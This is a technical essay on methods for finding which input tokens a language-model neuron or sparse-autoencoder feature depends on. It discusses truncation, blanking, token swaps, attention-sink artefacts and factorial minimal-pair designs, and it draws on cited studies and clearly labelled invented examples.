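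The average curves are smooth, but a single neuron's curve usually has distinct jumps. Because these jumps occur in different places for different neurons, they average out to a smooth curve, so a smooth average is not evidence that any one neuron's activation changes gradually.

One neuron in layer 4 depends on the phrase "category: reptiles". Its trajectories on different texts are identical over the phrase's five tokens, then separate. Each one jumps when the context reaches "idae", the ending of family names such as "Gekkonidae" (geckos). The distance to "idae" varies between texts. The importance scores spike at the same places, so truncation and blanking identify the same tokens for this neuron.

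A jump shows that adding a token raises the activation when everything to its right is present and everything to its left is missing. The same token may not matter in the full text if other tokens are redundant with it or inhibit the neuron.

### From neurons to SAE features

The best-known later use of N2G is in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, where Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether explanations of their SAE features were too broad. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator would have been extremely expensive, so they used an improved version of N2G, which they describe as much cheaper but much less expressive.

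Their version starts from up to 16 texts drawn at random from all those that activate the feature, rather than from those that activate it most strongly. It finds the shortest ending of each text that keeps at least half of the original activation, then checks which tokens can be replaced with a padding token. Unlike the original, it also inserts a padding token at the beginning and checks whether the activation changes, in case the feature depends on absolute position.

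Precision and recall varied widely between features. One explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had 0.06 and 0.05. Features were easiest to describe when the autoencoder had many of them and allowed few to be active at once, and features from early layers of GPT-2 small were easier to describe than those from late layers. Gao and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small with N2G's predictions in place of the real feature values. This preserved more of the model's performance than using explanations based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, but they conclude that N2G can capture only very simple patterns.

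Written descriptions have since largely replaced it. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), OpenAI's approach of scoring an explanation by the activations it predicts has become standard for both neurons and SAE features. A description can cover "software licences" in two words, which a trie cannot do, but the language model that writes it usually works from whole texts and has to infer which tokens mattered. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) still builds graphs, one for each of a set of SAE features in GPT-2 small, but it links tokens that occur near each other when the feature is active, without deleting any. It would therefore link "laureate" to "Nobel" even if "laureate" had no effect on the activation.

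*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to N2G's aim of finding explicit rules that predict activations, and it scores them in much the same way. It derives the rules from the weights of GPT-2 small instead of from deletions. A typical rule is that a feature activates at "then" if "If" occurs anywhere earlier. About 100 such rules describe a majority of the features well, although features in later layers need more rules, which fit them less closely. The paper also describes some features that a deletion test would get wrong.

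### What truncation keeps and what it loses

The threshold of one half rests only on what Foote and colleagues call "empirical guidance". N2G looks for context if the firing token alone produces 49 per cent of the full activation, but at 51 per cent it records that the neuron needs no context, even though context supplies the other 49 per cent. The importance threshold then excludes more moderate effects, since a token becomes an ignore node even if its loss removes 70 per cent of the remaining activation. Reporting the whole trajectory, or at least the results at two or three thresholds, avoids this sharp cutoff.

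When tokens are redundant, N2G is biased towards recent ones. Suppose a neuron fires in German text and any three German words are enough. N2G adds context from the right, so it stops at the last three and marks them all as essential, although none of them is essential in the full text. Similarly, it would reduce the toy neuron's text to the last two cues, mark both as essential and omit the third. This is still more informative than deleting single tokens from the full text, which would reveal no dependence in either case. But the graph wrongly implies that the neuron depends only on the nearest sufficient tokens, and only texts with the words in a different order can correct this.

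A neuron or feature that counts occurrences of a token is even harder to capture. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. Truncation would stop after enough copies to reach half the activation and record them at their particular positions. The trie would not include the rule that more copies mean more activation.

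Inhibitory tokens cause two errors. The simpler one occurs when blanking a token raises the activation. The token's importance is then negative, which is below the threshold, so the token becomes an ignore node and the graph predicts firing whether or not it is present. Friedman and colleagues describe a feature that activates at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. When "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. They found such suppressing tokens for more than a quarter of features, even in the first layer. A suppressing token was also present in 5 to 25 per cent of the natural texts that contained a feature's main pair of tokens. Lists of top-activating texts will rarely include these cases, because suppression lowers the activation.

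The other error comes from truncation, which can remove an inhibitory token and an essential one together. Suppose the firing token contributes 4 to a neuron's input, the token before it contributes 4, and the token before that contributes −4. With a ReLU and no bias, the activation on the full text is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. Deleting only the middle token lowers the activation to 0, so that token is essential. But the firing token alone also gives 4, because truncation removes the inhibitory token too. N2G would stop there and report no dependence on context.

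The shortened text can also contain tokens that don't affect the activation. N2G keeps an unbroken stretch, so if an essential token lies 30 places back, the 29 tokens in between stay too. Blanking identifies most of them as incidental, but N2G represents each of these with an ignore node that matches exactly one token, so the distance stays fixed. A path with "idae" 30 places before the firing token will not match a text where it is 31 places before. The displayed graph leaves out the ignore nodes, so it appears to match "idae" at any distance, but N2G uses the fixed distance when it makes predictions. The rules that Friedman and colleagues extract avoid this problem because they have no fixed distances.

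Another weakness of blanking is that a padding token may be a kind of input the model rarely or never saw in training. Deleting the original token instead avoids this problem but shifts the positions of the remaining tokens.

### Moving the remaining tokens

Deleting "very" from "not very good" puts "not" directly before "good". A neuron that fires on "good" only when it immediately follows "not" will then start firing. "Very" affected the neuron only by separating the other two words, but the usual interpretation of the increase would be that "very" was inhibitory.

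How much a deletion disturbs the remaining tokens depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's own vector, so cutting 100 tokens off the front gives every remaining token a different starting vector. Llama rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so attention scores reflect the distance between two tokens. Cutting tokens off the front leaves the distances among the rest unchanged, but deleting one from the middle brings every token before it one place closer to every token after it.

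Some features respond to position directly. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found that the same two features were always the most frequently active. One is active on about 40 per cent of tokens and activates more towards the end of the context, and the other is active on about 35 per cent and activates more towards the beginning. Truncation would change both features' activations whatever words it removed, and a researcher who did not check for position could mistake this for a dependence on the missing words.

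### The token that ends up first

The third most active feature in those autoencoders responds to the first position. Its value there is almost always between 14.6 and 14.8, and its much smaller values elsewhere look uninterpretable. N2G's first step runs the model on the firing token alone, which puts that token in the first position. The feature would then have a value of about 14.7 for nearly any token, and the test would indicate that each of these tokens activates the feature without context.

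That feature is a symptom of something that affects whole models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. These "massive activations" are coordinates of the residual stream, not neuron activations as defined here. The largest was 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, against a median of 0.2, and 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, against 0.3. They occur in the same few coordinates whatever the text. The first token has them in all the language models studied, and in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B only the first token does.

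The values hardly vary with the input, but the models depend on them. Sun and colleagues found that setting them to zero in LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, from 4.88 to 5,729. Perplexity stayed at 4.88 when they set the values to their average. The tokens that carry these values are also attention sinks, meaning they attract most of the attention in later layers.

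Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested whether massive activations depend on the token itself by placing each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of tokens produced massive activations there, but few did so at later positions. Most of the tokens that did not produce them at the first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

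They trace the effect to the first token having nothing before it. In every attention head, it can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so the attention block applies the same fixed linear map to the first token of every text. This pushes the token's vector in a particular direction, which one or two early MLP layers amplify enormously. The large values then stay in the residual stream until a layer near the end of the model cancels them.

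For tests of token dependence, the next normalisation matters more than the size of the values, because it makes the vectors of different first tokens nearly identical. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, which is mostly determined by the few huge coordinates, so all the other coordinates shrink almost to zero.

Truncation can therefore go wrong in two ways. If it leaves the firing token first, a neuron in a middle layer receives almost the same input for any word, so its activation barely depends on the word. If it leaves an essential context token first, the neuron may fail to fire even though that token is present, because later attention heads can no longer get the token's meaning from its position. Only heads in the first few layers, before the large values appear, can still copy that meaning to other positions.

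In the second case, N2G would add one more token on the left. This token would take the first position, so the essential token would become readable again and the neuron would fire. In the invented example, "Nobel Peace Prize" might give an activation of 1 and "the Nobel Peace Prize" an activation of 6. The trajectory would jump at "the" only because "the" occupies the first position. Blanking helps here because a padding token can fill that position just as well, so N2G would turn "the" into an ignore node.

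According to Gao and colleagues, the residual stream in GPT-2 small is more than ten times as long at the first position as elsewhere, except in the early layers and the last one. The artefact from these large values therefore doesn't affect neurons in the first layer or two, although changes of position still can. N2G also worked best on these neurons, but the greater complexity of later neurons explains that at least as well as the artefact does.

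### Models with and without a start token

Many developers put a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text, and this token normally becomes the attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to it on a typical prompt.

They argue that the attention sink is useful because it limits how much information mixes between tokens. In Gemma 7B, they examined a first-layer head that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token has the smallest value vector of the tokens shown, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there. The heads in the toy neuron used the first token in the same way.

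Deleting the start token removes this default. Suppose a head gives it a weight of 0.9 and gives ten other tokens 0.01 each. If the start token is deleted and no other sink replaces it, the ten weights rise to 0.1 each, and a token that was incidental in the full text may appear essential. Barbero and colleagues saw this kind of effect in Gemma 7B. When they changed a single word, for instance from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's internal vectors without the start token than with it.

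Whether another token becomes the sink depends on the model's training. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters in several ways and tested each with and without the start token. The table shows the share of attention heads whose average attention to the first token was at least 30 per cent.

| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
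| No start token | Start token added | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No start token | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Start token always first | Start token kept | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Start token always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A model trained without a start token uses whichever token comes first as its attention sink, so truncation gives it a new sink and the text still works as input. If a model was always trained with a start token, removing that token eliminates its attention sinks almost entirely. Its predictions then become so poor that a neuron's activation on the truncated text is little evidence of how the neuron normally behaves.

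The same truncation can create a new sink in one model and leave another with none. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found massive activations in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the start token was present. In the Gemma 3 models, the massive activations persisted without it but were much smaller. All the Gemma models also predicted text less well without the start token. OLMo-2 7B had no massive activations even with a start token.

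### Keeping the first token and the positions

If the model's developers always used a start token in training, the researcher should put it in front of every shortened text, including the firing token alone. For a model trained without one, the researcher can put the same neutral token in front of the full text and every shortened version, so that the first position stays constant. This seems to do little harm, since Barbero and colleagues found that adding a start token to a model trained without one barely changed its attention sinks or its loss.

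Even if the first token is kept constant, deleting other tokens can remove attention sinks elsewhere in the text. Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that in LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also carries massive activations. If a text has only one full stop, deleting it removes a sink, and the neuron may appear to depend on punctuation. In Mixtral, the tokens with massive activations include "and" and "of". Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on ordinary words such as "cold" and "polished" in some Gemma 3 models and in Falcon-7B.

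Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variation in the residual stream lies along its single strongest direction, which massive activations dominate. Leaving out the first position reduced that share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7 per cent. Protecting the first token should therefore mostly work in Llama but not in Qwen.

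Their results also help in choosing which SAE features to test. When they retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart. Most of the 50 were partly aligned with the dominant direction and helped to reconstruct it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that help reconstruct the dominant direction fire almost exclusively at the start token. If a researcher removes the start token and an ordinary word takes its place, these features may fire at that word, and the test will show a dependence that has nothing to do with the word's meaning.

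Adding a start token is not enough to keep positions fixed. One way to fix them is to leave the text whole and block attention to the unwanted tokens from every later position in every layer. This also keeps the original first token in place. The heads still redistribute the weight they gave to the blocked tokens, but in a head with a strong attention sink, most of that weight goes to the sink, where it has little effect. The block has to cover every later position because a token in between could otherwise pick up information from the unwanted tokens and pass it to the neuron's position.

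The other option is to replace the removed tokens with the same number of filler tokens. Padding tokens are easy to use but unfamiliar to many models. Ordinary text on an unrelated subject is more natural, but no text is neutral for every neuron, so it is safer to try several fillers and compare the results. An English paragraph about gardening, for example, is a poor filler for a neuron that responds to English. Gao and colleagues add a single padding token at the front, a check that takes only one extra run and can show whether a longer comparison is worthwhile. But this both changes the first token and shifts all the positions, and either could cause a change in activation.

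Some newer designs may make these precautions less necessary. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with a gate on each attention head or channel, which lets the model reduce a head's output without sending its attention to a sink. Gating each channel cut the share of sinks from 46 to 4.5 per cent and the largest internal value from 3,818 to 202, without making predictions worse. Changes to normalisation removed the large values but left the sinks. Truncating the input to a gated model would still put a different token first, but that token would keep more of its meaning.

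How often the first-token artefact changes the result for a particular neuron is still unknown. The studies of sinks measured attention, internal values and loss, but did not compare lists of essential tokens with and without these precautions. A researcher can make this comparison for a single neuron by truncating the text twice, once leaving the gap empty and once filling it with a start token and unrelated text. If both versions give the same essential tokens, the artefact probably made no difference. If they differ, the filled version is usually more reliable, though its result depends partly on the filler chosen.

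## Replacing tokens with controlled alternatives

Filler tokens are chosen to carry as little information as possible, but a replacement that carries different information is often more useful. Suppose a neuron fires at "door" in "The guards near the doctor by the door" and may depend on the plural "guards". Deleting "guards" leaves the sentence without a subject and moves "door" one place to the left. Changing "guards" to "guard" changes only the number of the subject and keeps the grammar, the topic and every position the same. As with "Merkel" and "Biden", though, the swap cannot reveal a dependence on the word if the neuron responds equally to both versions.

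### Unfamiliar input

Deleting or masking a token often produces text unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried to explain why this is a problem for text classifiers, models that assign a label such as "positive" to a text. A common way to explain a classifier's decision is to remove words and measure how far its confidence falls.

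The usual objection, which Hase and colleagues credit to Hooker and colleagues, is that when a model's output falls after a word is replaced, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They argue that for one trained model the cause is clear, because the researcher replaced the word and the output changed. What would have happened if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model, trained on different data.

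Hase and colleagues object that replacing tokens can produce "socially misaligned" explanations, which convey a different kind of information than people assume. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every measurement compares the word's score with the score of a lone mask. The training data contained no masks, so the mask's score comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings.

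The same argument applies to neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation on a text falls from 5 to 1 when a researcher replaces a token with a blank, so the token looks essential. If training hardly changed the blank's vector, the value of 1 is partly due to chance, and another training run might have given 4. The drop is real, but its size is poor evidence of what the neuron learned to detect.

To make inputs with missing tokens familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, in which each batch also includes a copy of every text with most tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. They compared this with ordinary training, using five ways of removing tokens: blocking attention to them, replacing them with the mask token, cutting them out, setting their vectors to zero, and averaging over substitutes to which BERT assigns high probability. They removed 20, 50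 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and took the remaining accuracy as a sign of how familiar the reduced text was to the model.

With ordinary training, blocked attention and mask tokens preserved the most accuracy. Zero vectors did up to 10.5 points worse than masks, and BERT's substitutes were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Counterfactual training raised accuracy on the reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the methods it was tried with. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points.

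Accuracy is a doubtful measure of familiarity for the substitutes, though, because a substitute can change the correct answer. If BERT replaces "brilliant" with "dull", for example, a classifier should change its answer. Masks also had an advantage because they appeared constantly in BERT's original training, whereas most left-to-right models have no mask token.

Researchers cannot use retraining to study the neurons of an existing language model, because it would change them. Hase and colleagues also searched at random for sets of tokens whose removal lowers confidence, and found larger drops in the ordinary models than in the retrained ones on every dataset, by up to 24 points. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to push confidence to an extreme. Someone who tries many deletions on a neuron and reports the largest effect should expect a similar bias.

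How much an edit disrupts the model depends on the edit's size. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports that a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell by 3.5 points when one token was deleted, 2.2 points when one was replaced with BERT's suggestion, and 16.4 points when about half the words were deleted. Some of the 16.4-point drop must come from lost information, but single-token edits seem to have a fairly mild effect with either method.

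Later work has mostly moved towards natural replacements, but has not settled how best to replace tokens. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used language models to write the altered texts. Results were consistent across different generators, whereas other ways of replacing tokens gave inconsistent results. *ICE* (2026) finds that the evaluation of an explanation still depends on whether the test deletes tokens or replaces them with retrieved text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that altered inputs, including written counterfactuals, can trigger behaviour unrelated to the missing information, such as a refusal to answer.

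### What each replacement tests

Nanda suggests several quick edits for working out what a neuron needs: add noise to each token's embedding (the vector with which the token enters the model), replace the token with a random one, try synonyms and opposites, and put extra tokens between the existing ones. Sampling a substitute from a language model is a further option, and N2G's DistilBERT step is an example of it. For all the edits that put one token in another's place, the effect of token i can be written as

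effect(i) = a(x) − average of a(x with v in place of token i),

where x is the original text and the average runs over the alternatives v that the researcher chose. Choosing the alternatives amounts to choosing the question.

| Edit | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the embedding | Does the activation survive if this vector is garbled? | The noisy vector belongs to no token, and the result depends on the noise level |
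| Random token | Does the neuron need this token, or one like it, more than an arbitrary one? | The text may become nonsense, and one draw may be unlucky |
| Synonym | Does the neuron need this word or only its meaning? | Synonyms also differ in tone, frequency and number of tokens |
| Opposite, or another word of the same kind | Does the neuron distinguish these two words? | The test misses whatever the words share |
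| Sampled substitute | Does the token add anything that its surroundings do not imply? | The substitute may bring the same information back |
| Extra token in between | Do two tokens have to be next to each other? | Positions shift, and the extra token may have its own effect |

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 at "soup" in "a bowl of hot soup". The activation falls to 5 when "warm" replaces "hot", to 5.5 when "cold" does, and to 0.5 when the random word "ledger" does. Together, these results suggest that the activation depends on the presence of a temperature word, and much less on which one.

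Random replacement works better when tokens are drawn in proportion to their frequency. Uniform draws produce odd texts because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare words and fragments. Random replacement also requires several draws, because any one token might happen to excite or inhibit the neuron.

Sampled substitutes give the most natural texts but tend to understate a token's importance. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 at "Prize" in "Nobel Peace Prize" and 1 when another word replaces "Nobel". A good sampler might restore "Nobel" 90 per cent of the time. The average activation is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so the measured effect of "Nobel" is only 0.5. Excluding the original token from the samples raises the effect to 5, but this doesn't help with a neuron that detects German, because the sampler will replace one German word with another. *ICE* raises the same concern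 about retrieved text, which may preserve some of the signal the test is meant to remove, although this seems to vary with the language and the model.

### Noise against swaps

The best evidence that the choice of edit changes conclusions comes from activation patching, which finds the parts of a model that matter for a prediction. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, copies one component's activation from the normal run into the corrupted run, and checks whether the right answer returns. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: adding strong random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and replacing those tokens with the same number of related ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

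When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with swaps. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. In GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads for the same task, completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, so they examined the attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers swapped the second "John" for "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" as they had to "Mary" before. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).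 Repairing an earlier group of heads, which normally guide the copying, restored all of the model's preference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

They do not conclude that results from noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did. But they recommend swaps wherever a comparable token of the same length exists. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the effect of noise is very sensitive to its level. With slightly weaker noise than the original experiments used, the model can still recover the right answer, so the noise may not have removed the information it was meant to remove.

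These experiments located components and did not test which tokens a neuron depends on, but their attention result matters for such tests. Noise on "John" changed how strongly the heads attended to "Mary", so a neuron that depends only on "Mary" could lose its input after an edit to a different word. Swaps can cause this too, but probably less often, because the model learned where to attend from ordinary sentences, not noisy ones.

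The choice of token to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy the name, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" found all of them with almost every technique.

### Changing two words in all combinations

Two sentences that differ in a single respect are called a minimal pair. One pair can show that a change matters in one context. To separate the effects of two words, a researcher needs four sentences, in what statisticians call a two-by-two factorial design:

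- The guard near the doctor by the door
- The guard near the doctors by the door
- The guards near the doctor by the door
- The guards near the doctors by the door

"Guard" is the subject, which determines whether the next verb should be "is" or "are". "Doctor" is a distractor, a noun that could lead a model to choose the wrong verb form. The phrase "by the door" gives all four sentences the same firing token, "door", in the same position. Without it, the researcher would have to read the activation at the distractor, and every change to the distractor would also change the firing token.

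Write SS, SP, PS and PP for the activations in the four cells, with the subject's number first and the distractor's second. Then

subject effect = ½ [(PS − SS) + (PP − SP)],

distractor effect = ½ [(SP − SS) + (PP − PS)],

interaction = (PP − SP) − (PS − SS).

The interaction measures how far the effect of the subject depends on the distractor. Here are four neurons with invented activations.

| Neuron | SS | SP | PS | PP | Subject effect | Distractor effect | Interaction |
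|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the subject | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Follows the distractor | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Needs both plural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Fires on a mismatch | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6.0 |

If plurals tend to occur together in a corpus, most of its examples will fall in SS and PP. The neuron that depends on the subject, the one that depends on the distractor, and the one that requires both to be plural behave almost identically in those two cells, so telling them apart requires examples from the other two.

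Changing one word at a time from a single starting sentence is also not enough. For the neuron that activates only when both words are plural, single changes reveal the dependence if the starting sentence is PP but not if it is SS. The interaction has to be reported as well, because main effects can miss a dependence. The mismatch neuron depends entirely on the two words, but both of its main effects are zero. Changing either word from singular to plural raises the activation when the other word is singular and lowers it by the same amount when the other word is plural.

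An interaction can come from the activation function alone, even when the effects of the two words simply add up before it. Suppose a plural subject adds 2 to a neuron's input, a plural distractor adds 1, and the bias is −2. Before the activation function, the four cells hold −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the interaction is zero. After a ReLU, they hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the interaction is 1. The value before the activation function is therefore worth recording too, because it shows whether the effects simply add up.

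In practice, researchers repeat the design with many different nouns and average the results within each cell, so that the outcome does not depend on something specific to guards or doctors. The design can also include more words, each of which doubles the number of cells. For example, the eight combinations of cues that would reveal the toy neuron's behavior form a two-by-two-by-two design.

### Number units in an LSTM

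The classic use of this design on individual units predates current models. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, a network that processes one word at a time and updates a memory value in each of its units. Their model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia. For each of the four cells of the design, they wrote 600 sentences, such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", and checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

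They then set each unit to zero in turn, and two units had a noticeably larger effect than the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where the drop in accuracy was under 10 per cent.

| Subject and distractor | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
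| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Even with a singular subject, unit 988 appears dispensable if the second noun is also singular, probably because the rest of the network can take the number from that noun. Removing unit 988 made little difference on an existing set of natural sentences, so the researchers would have missed this unit without the controlled sentences.

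This shows how the units affect the verb. To find out which noun the units themselves depend on, Lakretz and colleagues tracked the memory values through the sentences in which the nouns differ in number. They trained a simple classifier to read the subject's number from the network when the subject appears, then applied it at each later word. For units 776 and 988, the classifier kept working past the distractor, so these units still carried the subject's number. For the rest of the network, its score, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell to about 0 at the distractor. The classifier was reliably wrong there because the other units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten individual units that switched in this way, which they call short-range units.

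An LSTM unit has gates that control whether it keeps its old value and whether it accepts a new one. The paper uses these gates to explain why the two long-range units, 776 and 988, don't store the distractor, even though the network receives it. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, and its connections push the gates of 776 and 988 towards keeping the old value and blocking new input.

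Even when the model chose the wrong verb form, the long-range units almost always encoded the correct grammatical number, and Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units may have interfered. A token can therefore affect a model's output without affecting the neuron under study, so testing the output cannot replace testing the activation.

### The same question in a transformer

Transformers have no such memory cell, and attention can retrieve the subject's grammatical number whenever it is needed. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced this process in the 16-layer Pythia-1b. Their sentences begin with phrases like "The guard near the doctors" and come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Half of the distractor nouns are singular and half are plural. They reduced the main route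 from subject to verb to 18 neurons and one attention head.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject. Comparing only singular and plural nouns could not distinguish a neuron that detects plurals from one that is suppressed by singulars, so Yao and colleagues also tested words that are not nouns. One neuron in layer 5 had a mean activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on the other words, which makes it a plural detector.

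The other eight neurons are the ones that depend on a context token, and they act at the end of the phrase, where the model predicts the verb. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 averaged 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. Neuron 4146 in the same layer showed the opposite pattern, averaging −0.05 after plural subjects and 1.67 after singular ones. Because the distractors are balanced, the difference of 2.94 for neuron 1160 is its subject effect.

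Yao and colleagues do not report activations separately for singular and plural distractors, but their averages set limits on them. The model's activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17. Phrases with singular subjects average −0.06, so if they are split equally between the two types of distractor, neither group can average more than about 0.05. So neuron 1160 stays nearly inactive after a singular subject, even when the distractor is plural. Phrases with plural subjects average 2.88, but both groups could be near that value, or one could average 4 and the other 1.76. The published averages therefore show that the subject's number matters, but not whether the distractor's number changes the strength of the response. A further complication is that the phrase ends with the distractor, so changing its number also changes the token on which the neuron fires.

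The distractor affects the model's behaviour. The fully trained model got 94.8 per cent of the pairs right, and its errors came in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes the same weakness in language models more generally. As with the LSTM, these errors do not show whether any particular neuron depends on the distractor.

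The attention head got some of its information about the subject's number from the preposition's position. When Yao and colleagues altered only what the head read from one position at a time, the effect was 0.38 for the subject's position, 0.18 for the preposition's and 0.02 for the distractor's. The word "near" is the same in both sentences of a pair, but by the time the head reads its position, the vector there contains information about the subject's number. Swapping an input token also captures its influence through later positions, which looking at a single attention weight would miss.

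They also checked whether the circuit still works when the sentence changes. They replaced its activations with those from the opposite sentence and measured how far the model's preference between verb forms moved, as a percentage of the effect of changing the subject itself. The shift was 83 per cent for the original sentences and stayed between 81 and 88 per cent when they added adjectives or opening phrases, but it fell to 42 per cent when they added an adverb at the end, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons at the end may work only after a noun phrase. The four sentences about guards therefore end in "door". Ending them in an adverb such as "often" would also keep the firing token constant, but the neurons might hardly respond there.

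Researchers can also use minimal pairs to search a whole model for relevant units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran seven language models on 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical rules. They selected the 1 per cent of units whose activation at the last token differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. The drop for the selected units ranged from 0.8 per cent in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 per cent in Gemma.

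Such a search shows that a unit responds to the difference between two sentences, but not which word it depends on. Two of the rules concern agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this book", with the noun changing in one set of pairs and the determiner in the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units selected using the two sets overlapped by 86 per cent. Many of these units may respond to the mismatch between the words, like the last neuron in the invented table, so the change of noun in one set is not enough to show that they depend on the noun. Confirming that they respond to the mismatch would require testing all four combinations of determiner and noun.

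### Rewriting to remove one property

Many properties, such as a polite tone, do not depend on a single word, so researchers cannot test whether a feature responds to them by swapping one token. Writing hundreds of matched texts by hand is slow, so researchers now ask a language model to write them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan and colleagues gave Gemini the description of one SAE feature and a document in which the feature was active, and asked for a paraphrase that removed only that feature. They repeated this for up to 50 features in each of 1,000 documents per dataset.

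They measured the change in the target feature and in all the other active features, each as a fraction of the feature's typical activation. In the best case, on academic peer reviews, the target changed by 0.74 and the others by 0.14 on average. For one set of features on a broader collection of texts, the changes were 0.31 and 0.17, so rewriting changed the other features more than half as much as the target. Many common features in that collection responded to punctuation or the ends of sentences, which a paraphrase can rarely remove while keeping the meaning.

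Reporting the change in the other features is good practice, since it shows how controlled the edit was. But a rewrite only begins to show which tokens a feature depends on, because it changes many tokens at once. Dugan and colleagues also recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the document, not its activation at a fixed firing token. If the firing token survives the rewrite, a researcher can narrow the result down by restoring the original words one at a time. The result also depends on the feature's description. If a feature fires at "Tom" only after "Hello" and the description mentions only "Tom", the rewriter will remove the name and leave the greeting untested.

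### Keeping the tokens aligned

A swap that looks small can change the model's input a lot. A singular noun may be one token and its plural two. In the earlier example, "Eiffel" takes three tokens, so replacing it with a one-token name moves " Tower" two positions to the left. A researcher who still reads the activation at the old position may be reading it at the wrong word, and may mistake the result for a large effect. A stray space can also change the input, because a word with a space before it is usually a different token from the same word without one.

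Lakretz and colleagues did not face this problem because the LSTM they studied took whole words as input. Yao and colleagues avoided it by using only nouns and verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token.

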